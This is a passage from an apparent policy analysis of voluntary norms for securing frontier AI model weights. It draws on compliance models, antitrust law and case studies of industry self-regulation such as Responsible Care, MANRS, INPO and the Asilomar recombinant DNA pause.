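Most of b is the protection of trade secrets. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023) called weights the core intellectual property behind AI systems. But b is limited, because a model loses commercial value as newer ones appear, and a terrorist who steals it may do enormous harm without taking any customers from the developer.

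c rises steeply with each security level. At SL1 and probably SL2, b exceeds c, so a frontier developer would take those measures without any norm. At SL5, neither b nor any plausible loss of reputation seems large enough to outweigh c. A norm is most likely to make a difference between these levels, perhaps around SL3, which is about where the best-known developers seem to be stuck.

Employees can supply some of the pressure to follow a norm that no one enforces. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. He gives no figures, and he is praising his own company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier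 Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever they think it values, and so mislead its rivals about what recruits want. It is unclear how many researchers would choose an employer for its weight security, which mostly slows their own work.

Most customers care mainly about their own data and a reliable service. A government that buys AI also has to deal with the consequences if a foreign agency steals the model, so it cares about a part of e that other customers ignore. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, points out that the US government is a major buyer of AI and that its choices influence other buyers, so losing its business could be a large part of r.

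An insurer that covered a developer against lawsuits could likewise charge more if the developer's security were weak. This incentive is the most speculative, because an insurer would need to know how often weights are stolen and how much damage follows, and insurers have very little experience to go on.

Investors have not always punished caution. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay to its next model in November 2026. This is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders make restraint impossible, since it covers only one morning in a volatile market.

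The same announcement gives a rough idea of d. According to Parekh, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. One would expect this gap if waiting puts a company at a disadvantage that would be much smaller if its rivals had to wait too.

### Fear of regulation

A company may also comply because it expects legislators to pass a law if it doesn't. In mid-September 2026, US senators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. But *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, described the measure as unlikely to pass because President Trump had said existing powers were adequate.

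This incentive depends on how likely the law is and how much worse it would be for the company than the norm. One developer's negligence could lead to a law that burdens the whole industry, but each developer may leave the effort of preventing it to the others. This is less of a problem in frontier AI than in an industry with thousands of firms, because each of the few leading developers knows that a theft from it alone would probably create enough political support for a law.

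### Who would notice

All these penalties depend on someone noticing the shortfall. For security, the chance of that, q, is probably low because outsiders see so little of it. Employees can see much more, but they may lose their jobs if they speak up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a more direct way to raise q. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies, and it has since begun working with such evaluators. In the model, raising q from 0.1 to 0.3 turns free-riding into a coordination problem that a norm might solve. But a company at q = 0.1 has no reason to invite evaluators in unless it already meets the standard and wants people to know.

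Norms on sharing weights face almost the opposite problem. Everyone can see that a developer has published a model, so q is close to 1 for the release itself, though the quality of the testing beforehand is harder to see. The uncertain term is r, because many users are grateful for open weights, and a developer that releases a risky model may gain more admirers than critics.

### How a norm becomes a habit

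The model treats r as fixed, but people's disapproval of a practice can grow. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how this happens among states. A norm begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper behaviour who try to persuade others. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, and helped found what became the ICRC. Entrepreneurs usually need an organisation to work from, and its other purposes influence the norm that results.

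If a norm's advocates persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and then spreads quickly, in what Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years, often without much pressure at home. By that stage governments are responding mostly to each other. They want to belong and to be seen as legitimate by other states, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Finally the norm becomes a habit, and hardly anyone discusses whether to follow it. Professional training helps form that habit because it teaches people what to value as well as what to do.

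Finnemore and Sikkink found that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm, though they had no theory of why it happens. One possible reason, suggested by the two stable outcomes at q = 0.3, is that once enough others comply, compliance becomes the better choice for the rest. In their account, besides changing expectations, peer pressure raises r, and in the last stage nobody calculates whether to comply.

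The one-third figure is not much use for frontier AI, where a third of the leading developers might be two companies. The other criterion, whether critical states have joined, is more helpful. Some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, such as the countries that made land mines. In May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban on mines, and by December 124 had backed the treaty. The United States refused, but the ban still meant fewer mines. A norm against publishing a dangerous model fails much more easily, because one capable developer that ignores it can supply the whole world. Security norms still help when some companies ignore them, since each company that complies leaves thieves one fewer target, at least until an equally capable model becomes public.

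The norm on securing weights is probably still in the first stage, with RAND and the SL5 Task Force as its entrepreneurs, but there are some signs of progress. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for justifications, because a government that explains why it still needs land mines is acknowledging that others expect it to give them up. Anthropic offered a justification of this kind when it remarked that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security, which it would have had no reason to say if it recognised no norm.

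The norm also has some of the features that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with success. RAND's security levels are specific, and they extend practices that security professionals already learn. The norm's main disadvantage is its weak emotional appeal. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread well, especially when the link between cause and effect is short, but the link between a badly configured server and a future victim is long and hypothetical.

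*Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) argues that even norms that reach the last stage remain open to challenge, however widely people accept them. For model weights, a new efficiency race or a change of management could lead companies to reconsider whether 24-hour delays and two-person approval are worth the trouble.

### Voluntary programmes as clubs

In *Green Clubs* (2013), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash explain compliance through the benefits of membership, treating voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. A firm that joins agrees to do more for the environment than the law requires, and in return it can use the programme's name. The name is what economists call a club good: any number of members can benefit from it at once, but the club can exclude everyone else. It is also more believable than the firm's own claims, which outsiders can't easily check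 and the firm can quietly abandon.

A club has to decide how much to demand of its members. Strict standards make the name more valuable but put off firms that would not earn enough from it. A larger membership makes the name better known, but if every firm belongs, membership no longer distinguishes any of them. Some programmes deal with these trade-offs by offering tiers. The green building scheme LEED has four, from Certified to Platinum, and RAND's five security levels could serve the same purpose.

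The club also has to stop members from taking the benefit without doing the work, which Potoski and Prakash call shirking. The tools against it, which they call "swords", are outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. They are needed because a firm in the model can otherwise do better by shirking than by complying. Suppose, leaving competition aside, that membership is worth 20 to a firm at q = 0.1. If the firm joins and complies, its result is 60 − 100 + 20 = −20, the same as if it had stayed out, so any larger benefit makes honest membership attractive. But if it joins and shirks, it keeps the 20 and faces only a 10% chance of losing that along with the 200, for an expected result of −2.

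If the club's audits raise q to 0.3 for members, the shirker's result falls to −46 and honest membership becomes the better choice. Without audits, the club's name would have to be worth 200 to keep members honest. A voluntary club can therefore overcome free-riding, but only if it goes beyond publishing a norm and supplies both a reward and a real chance of detection.

The best-known supporting evidence concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. The comparison allowed for each facility's earlier record and for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to join. Potoski and Prakash attributed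 the improvement to the standard's reputation and outside audits, but this explanation was conjecture. The result is encouraging, but the facilities were complying with laws that a regulator could enforce, and a club for weight security would have much less state support.

Larger rewards do not guarantee more members. In a paper from Harvard's Kennedy School, Nash found that the government-run environmental programmes that offered businesses the most regulatory relief tended to have the fewest members, and linked this to how agencies designed the programmes. Similarly, a government that offered AI developers lighter inspections in exchange for SL4 could still attract few applicants if the entry conditions were demanding.

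A club for securing model weights would also need outsiders willing to reward its members, and Potoski and Prakash warn that the public may fail to reward club members. Consumers are unlikely to choose a chatbot by its security level. Government buyers and large companies might, particularly if an auditor could confirm the level in a single certificate.

### Joining for cover and delaying the law

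Critics of voluntary programmes often say that the worst firms join to hide behind the good ones, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the usual example. The arithmetic above supports this criticism when violations are rarely detected. Programmes can respond by auditing members and expelling those who fall short, but an industry body that depends on its members' fees may be reluctant to do this. An alternative for model weights is to publicly credit each company for the security level an auditor has confirmed, rather than crediting everyone who signs.

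Critics also worry that promises delay legislation. When seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether these would be a foundation for regulation or an obstacle to it. Three years later Congress was still negotiating. On 29 September 2026, two weeks after the reports of a Senate duty of care, six AI companies signed another accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

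The accord may not have prevented any new rules, since Trump already seemed unwilling to sign them, though its timing looks suspicious. Not all the companies oppose legislation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as supporting "Whatever we can get through" Congress. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single noncompliant company could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

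If firms comply because they fear regulation, a promise that persuades the government not to regulate also removes their reason to keep it. Suppose that half of r, or 100, is the expected cost of a harsh law. Once the government drops the law, r falls to 100, and at q = 0.3 the left side of the inequality falls from 120 to 90. The firm stops complying even though the norm hasn't changed. A government that prefers voluntary measures should therefore keep a bill ready and say what evidence would lead it to act.

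Liu's example of the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights is a warning that a law expected to follow a voluntary norm may never pass. The Obama administration published it in 2012 as a voluntary framework that it meant to turn into law. Industry and privacy campaigners both criticized the administration's 2015 draft bill, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Companies that had ignored the framework because they assumed no law would follow were right.

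### Rules that suit incumbents

Large developers may also favour norms that smaller competitors cannot afford. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes this charge against Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted while urging governments to require the same of others. The column cites the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which moralists and smugglers both support a ban on alcohol, and says that here the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, said that AI companies' wish for permission to coordinate "sure sounds like moat digging", according to NDTV Profit.

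Some security requirements weigh more heavily on small firms. SL3 requires at least two dozen security staff, which would be nearly a quarter of a company with 100 employees. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford them, but the burden would be unreasonable for a firm that builds modest models. The obvious remedy is to tie the required security level to how dangerous the model is. Diario TI reports that Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies altogether.

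An unenforced norm is also hard to use against competitors, because they can ignore it. Ignoring it becomes harder as customers and governments start to insist on compliance, so small developers and outsiders should have a say in the drafting before then. A company's self-interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, since a company can profit from a safeguard that the public needs.

### Antitrust

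In the coordination case, firms need confidence in one another. The easiest way to get it is to make an agreement, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering its justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in development could fall into this category. A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk because there is no agreement, but it may let a competitor take the lead.

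Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defecting make a joint promise more credible, but they also make it easier to attack in court because they help to prove that an agreement exists. Safety is not a reliable defence. The Supreme Court rejected it when the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a defence based on catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

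Developers are already cautious about cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, shares some safety information among its members. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes its director, Chris Meserole, as testifying that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust concerns. Lehane, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver. Both statements can be true if the companies kept to topics with less antitrust risk. They also suggest that companies can use antitrust law as an excuse not to cooperate, since it does not seem to prevent all cooperation.

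A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that share information about certain serious AI risks or coordinate delays in releasing models. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and they would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The article in Just Security supports the bill, and its writers are from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported another attempt at an antitrust exemption in September. Opponents include lawmakers and smaller technology companies who fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

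Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law. Guidance would be quicker than a statute, but Just Security notes that it would not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law.

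The antitrust risk is probably much smaller for securing weights than for withholding them. A company that limits access to its servers can still sell as much as it likes, whereas a joint decision not to publish models looks like a limit on output. A security norm could also look like a limit on output if it involved every developer postponing its next model until the developer reached SL3. Calling the norm non-binding would not necessarily remove the risk, because companies can break antitrust law with an informal understanding.

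Norms drafted by independent experts have an advantage here because each developer can read the text, decide for itself whether to adopt it, and publish an auditor's findings without promising its competitors anything. Those findings give its rivals some evidence that it will comply, perhaps enough to raise their confidence above the model's 50% threshold. Felstead considers a similar arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. He finds it easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still risky if one company's failed test obliges the others to stop work.

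## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Other industries have run voluntary programmes for decades, and a few of these programmes produced enough public data for researchers to measure what members did. The data are hard to interpret, mainly because companies usually choose whether to join. Members may behave better than non-members because they were better companies to begin with, or worse because the programme attracted companies that wanted to hide poor conduct. Only some of these programmes have had a good study that tries to separate the effect of membership from differences in the kind of company that joins.

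### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices covering areas such as waste, worker safety and emergency planning.

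The codes left much to members' discretion, as King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

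King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They used reports from 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

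The firms that joined polluted more than similar firms and tended to work in more polluting branches of the industry. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. From 1990 onwards, members improved relative to their peers more slowly than non-members did. The difference was statistically significant but small, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in firms' annual improvement.

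That comparison controlled for size, visibility and existing emissions, but members could still have differed from non-members in unmeasured ways. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself over time, and the difference was no longer significant. This second test is weak evidence in either direction because it relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, of which there were few (membership grew from 130 firms to 160). King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed it.

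The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about two. Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme had a benefit that would make it look worse in a comparison of members with non-members. King and Lenox also mention the possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start.

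Two economists later dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used factors that influenced whether a firm joined but should not have affected how much a given plant polluted, including the characteristics of the firm's other plants and whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline.

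The 15.9% figure depends on the assumption that those influences affected pollution only through membership. A firm that had belonged to the association for decades might also have had older plants, for example, which could explain some of the increase. The two analyses differ on whether the programme did harm, but neither found that members cut pollution faster.

The programme changed in 2002. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry reply to the research, saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. But King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and the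 economists' data end in 2001, so neither dataset can show whether outside certification reduced pollution. The closest evidence is Potoski and Prakash's favourable result for ISO 14001, which requires outside audits.

All these results come from the United States. According to *Voluntary Codes*, chemical associations in many countries do not require their members to join Responsible Care, and some national programmes are less rigorous than Canada's.

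### Voluntary standards on the American grid

In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Utilities share electricity when demand is high, so a utility that neglects its equipment can cause failures at neighbouring utilities while suffering only part of the damage. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led to the creation of an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, includes NERC's history among the case studies it compares.

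NERC could write standards but had no legal authority to enforce them, and some companies did not fully comply. In August 2003, the largest blackout in the grid's history cut power to about 50 million people. The official investigation found that an Ohio utility and others had violated NERC's standards, for example by failing to warn neighbouring systems of trouble. NERC had been asking for legal backing, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave it the authority to penalise companies. The industry still drafts the standards through NERC, but they now become mandatory once a federal regulator approves them.

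Because the standards were meant for the whole industry, selection into membership is a minor problem, but there is also no group of outsiders to compare with, so the only possible comparison is over time. Blackouts on this scale are so rare that a decade without one after 2005 would prove little, and two of them 38 years apart could even mean that the voluntary standards worked tolerably well in between. Mitch and colleagues give no compliance rates for either period. Better evidence is that NERC, which ran the voluntary programme and knew most about it, asked Congress for penalties.

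Mandatory standards can be undemanding. In 2019 federal auditors found that the power grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. Companies that draft their own rules have a reason to keep them modest if they expect to be penalised for breaking them.

### Routing security on the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. Their protocol has no built-in way to check an announcement, so a network can claim someone else's addresses, by mistake or to intercept traffic. The harm usually falls on customers rather than the network that could have prevented it. In 2014 a group of operators launched the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS). Members agree to register the addresses they announce in a public database, to block customers'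 announcements that do not match such records, and to keep their contact details up to date. MANRS also recommends that internet providers block traffic with forged sender addresses, but does not require it.

Routing announcements are public, so outsiders can check MANRS members' behaviour without their cooperation. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent study of whether members kept their promises. In May 2022, 95% of internet providers' member networks met the registration rule, which requires valid records for at least 90% of what they announce. 83% of members fully complied with the requirement to block bad announcements.

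The second figure makes MANRS look better than it should, because 359 of the 794 networks that Du and colleagues counted had passed on no customers' announcements and so complied automatically. Of the other 435, 301 (69%) complied, and the compliance rate fell steeply as network size increased.

| Size of member network | Networks that passed on customers' announcements | Fully complied |
|---|---|---|
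| Small (at most 2 customer networks) | 104 | 101 (97%) |
| Medium (3 to 180) | 307 | 200 (65%) |
| Large (more than 180) | 24 | 0 |

Full compliance was a demanding test, because a single mismatched announcement counted as a failure and many mismatches are clerical. At the median large member, only 2.5% of customers' announcements broke the rule. Du's team repeated the exercise that November, and APNIC's *Studying the conformance of MANRS members* (2023) reports that 25 of 27 large members still fell short. Most members complied, but those that broke the rule carried 96.7% of the address space that members passed on. Only 1.5% of what they carried had incorrect records. Whether a norm looks like a success can therefore depend on which measure of compliance is reported.

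Du and colleagues also compared members with non-members of similar size. About 61% of small members had valid entries in the more secure of the two kinds of database for every route they announced, against 25% of small non-members. For medium networks the figures were 41% and 24%. Members and non-members differed much less in blocking bad routes. Among large networks, 46% of members passed on no routes that this database marked as invalid, against 36% of non-members, but there were only 24 large members, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Small and medium members did no better than non-members.

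Well-run networks are probably more likely to join, which would explain some of the difference in registration. The members' average also rose after 2020 partly because MANRS opened a programme for cloud companies, which Amazon and Cloudflare, among others, joined. Organisations can choose which of their networks to enrol, and 30% of organisations left some out. In several that Du and colleagues examined closely, most of the networks left out met the registration standard anyway, so organisations don't seem to have been hiding poorly run ones.

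Blocking forged traffic was recommended rather than required, so it gives a rough check on whether members were simply better-run networks. If they were, they should have done better on this too. Du and colleagues cite research from 2019 that found no evidence that members were more likely than other networks to block forged traffic. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found 359 member networks among the 6,922 that, in 2023, passed on traffic from addresses that should never appear on the public internet. Requiring registration may therefore have made some difference, although members may just have registered their addresses because that is easier than filtering traffic.

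Telling members privately that they were falling short had mixed results. The Internet Society, which then hosted MANRS, sent them monthly reports but declined to name offenders publicly. Even so, 35 providers' networks failed the registration rule in all 12 weekly checks between February and May 2022. Du and colleagues contacted six organisations about their failures. Of the five that replied, two had found and fixed the cause, and the contacts at two did not know the monthly reports existed.

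Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested notices more rigorously in *Understanding Route Origin Validation (ROV) Deployment in the Real World*. They randomly assigned 962 networks that had passed on invalid routes to a control group or to one of six kinds of notice, some of which appealed to authority or to what other networks did. None of the notices significantly increased the rate at which operators fixed the problem. Random assignment removes the selection problem, though the sample was not limited to MANRS members. Asked why they did not comply, operators mentioned lack of time, old routers, software bugs and conflicts with their business interests, since a network that blocks a customer's announcement turns away traffic from someone who pays it.

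Qin and colleagues also found a problem with the norm itself. MANRS requires networks to filter the routes they receive from customers. In their simulations, networks stopped more invalid routes by filtering those from their upstream providers instead, which would also have been better for business. Some operators who broke the rule may therefore have been doing something more useful, but they would still lower the compliance rate.

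Later measurements are more encouraging but provide weaker evidence about MANRS. *Rapid Progress in BGP Route Origin Validation* (2023) reported that almost all the top-tier providers that academics could measure had perfect scores for blocking invalid routes. The test was narrower than the MANRS rule and did not compare members with non-members, so the progress may have come from customer demand, better equipment or competitors' example.

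According to MANRS (2022), a steering committee supervises audits of new applicants and can recommend suspending or expelling members that miss the minimum standard. As with ICoCA, expulsion matters only if customers care about it. The organisers seem to recognise this. By May 2026 Fernández-Cernuda Díaz, director of engagement at the Global Cyber Alliance, was promoting an extension called MANRS+ to corporate security chiefs as a way to manage supplier risk. The Alliance, a non-profit, took over the MANRS secretariat in January 2024, and its *MANRS Update* (2025) reports 12.5% more participants after a year.

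### Payment cards and nuclear plants

Two other private programmes had much stronger sanctions. The first is PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, which an industry council wrote in response to widespread card fraud. It has 12 requirements for anyone who handles card data. Card companies write the standard into their contracts with banks, and banks pass it on to merchants, though no general statute requires merchants to comply. A merchant that refuses can be fined or lose the ability to take cards.

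The penalty in this programme is so severe that hardly any merchant can risk it, so selection is a small problem, but there are also few outsiders to compare with. Mitch and colleagues give no figures on whether the standard reduced theft. They cite an independent evaluation which found that some of the tools used to scan merchants' systems from outside did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities. Some businesses therefore received certificates while serious weaknesses remained. The penalty depends on a test that a careless merchant can pass, and merchants have more reason to pass the test than to be secure.

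The second is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to review how each plant is run. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care, citing Joseph Rees, who studied both programmes and judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Rees noted that INPO dealt with fewer companies, that regulation had reduced competition among them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

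INPO rarely called on the regulator. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had revealed its assessment of a plant to the regulator twice, and in one of those cases the regulator inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. The operators' mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad review can cost the operator money even if the regulator never hears of it.

Rees's judgement that INPO deserves much of the credit is the most favourable verdict on any of the programmes, but it is the least supported by measurement. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The accident that led to INPO also led the government to tighten its own rules, and operators gained experience over time, both of which may also have contributed. Rees may well be right, but his judgement is an informed interpretation of a single case.

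### Comparing the programmes

The results might depend on whether outsiders can see members' conduct, whether someone independent checks it, what members lose by leaving, and whether a regulator could intervene.

| Programme | Visible conduct | Outside checks | Cost of leaving | Regulator in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Emissions, through public reports | None required | Loss of trade association membership | Yes for pollution, but not for the codes |
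| Grid standards before 2005 | Blackouts, but not the neglect behind them | Weak, with no power to penalise | No legal penalty for ignoring the standards | None with power to enforce the standards |
| MANRS | Most routing behaviour | Audit on entry, then private reports | Small | Distant; US regulators opened an inquiry in 2022 |
| PCI DSS | Little | Scans and assessments, some unreliable | Very high | Not needed; contracts do the work |
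| INPO | Little, except to peers | Regular peer reviews | High | Yes, with power to close a plant |

Five programmes are too few to establish which feature matters most, especially as the quality of the evidence varies so much. Visibility was clearly not enough for Responsible Care. Anyone could look up a member's emissions, but few people had the expertise to adjust them for toxicity, size and type of plant. Expulsion was also a weak threat because, as Nash points out, companies can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without belonging to it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free-riding as a further obstacle.

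MANRS also lacked strong checks and a real penalty for leaving, yet its members did much better than non-members on registration. The most likely reason is that registration is easy and specific. An operator can look up the 90% threshold and meet it with some paperwork, whereas a chemical company may have to rebuild a production line to cut its emissions. MANRS members did much less well where the programme asked for something harder or something that annoyed customers. In the compliance model's terms, a norm without enforcement worked reasonably well while c was small.

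King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who could be a regulator, an independent certifier or even the press. INPO and NERC's request for legal powers both fit that conclusion. PCI DSS is a partial exception, since its outsiders could impose sanctions but were not always well informed. King's later list of what successful programmes share, in the Tuck School article, also includes a forum for changing the rules. MANRS could use such a forum to reconsider which announcements its members should filter.

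A norm for securing model weights would have few of these advantages. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has a handful of large companies, but nuclear operators mostly did not compete with one another, and no regulator can shut down an AI developer for failing to meet SL3. A norm on sharing weights is closer to MANRS, because outsiders can test a released model, just as researchers could examine routing announcements.

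### Self-certification and missing data

Some of RAND's other case studies cover rules that were legally binding but relied on companies to report on themselves. In the early years of HIPAA, the American law that protects health records, the health department mostly accepted organisations' own assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread noncompliance, and many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department likewise let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. Audits of a sample in 2019 found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls, and some did not use multifactor authentication. The department has since required outside assessments for many contracts.

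Many contractors fell short of the rules even though they had agreed to them and could lose business over them. Legal force evidently does not make up for a lack of checking. The audits covered samples, so they do not give a failure rate for every hospital or contractor, but they show that a signed statement of compliance is weak evidence that the signer complies. This is a concern for AI because most of what outsiders know about weight security comes from the developers themselves.

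Checks also need staff. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, was so slow that some agencies used uncertified services instead. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its legal authority over their security lapsed in 2023. An auditor of AI developers would cover far fewer companies but need people who understand both AI systems and state hackers.

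Mitch and colleagues found that organisations complied less with regimes that had weak leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement. But because there is so little public data on security performance, they were "unable to draw firm conclusions" about which regimes made organisations most secure. Their four options for AI, which range from self-regulation to government enforcement, therefore rest more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence that such regimes reduced theft.

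The shortage of data is partly due to policy. The Responsible Care studies were possible only because a law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme, starting two years before it began. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Developers could start building a similar record for weights by publishing the results of their simulated thefts in the same form each year. Developers that reject the norm would also have to report, so that members could be compared with non-members.

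## Voluntary limits on sharing in biology and cryptography

In most voluntary industry programmes, companies agree to do their usual work more carefully, but a developer that follows a norm limiting the sharing of weights must withhold something that other people want and that it could easily hand over. Scientists and companies have attempted this kind of restraint with risky experiments, research papers, synthetic DNA and the editing of human embryos, and it worked best where someone else controlled the money or the materials.

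### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Some of them feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Berg had already shelved an experiment of his own. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the letter as a call for an international moratorium. No organisation could enforce the moratorium, but there is no well-known case of anyone breaking it.

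Scientists gave up little by pausing, which probably helped. Berg's committee had also asked for an international meeting to review the risks, and scientists had to wait only seven months for it. The meeting was held at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). Few laboratories could do the experiments, and nobody was selling anything that depended on them. The meeting's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet.

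At Asilomar, about 140 people, most of them biologists, replaced the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The safest experiments required only ordinary good practice. Riskier ones required specially built rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the participants agreed not to do a few kinds at all. Conscience was one motive, but a panel of lawyers had also warned them about liability for accidents, and many expected legislators to step in if scientists did nothing.

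The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes them as modeled on the scientists' recommendations. A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants, so within 16 months the scientists' own norm had become a condition of their funding.

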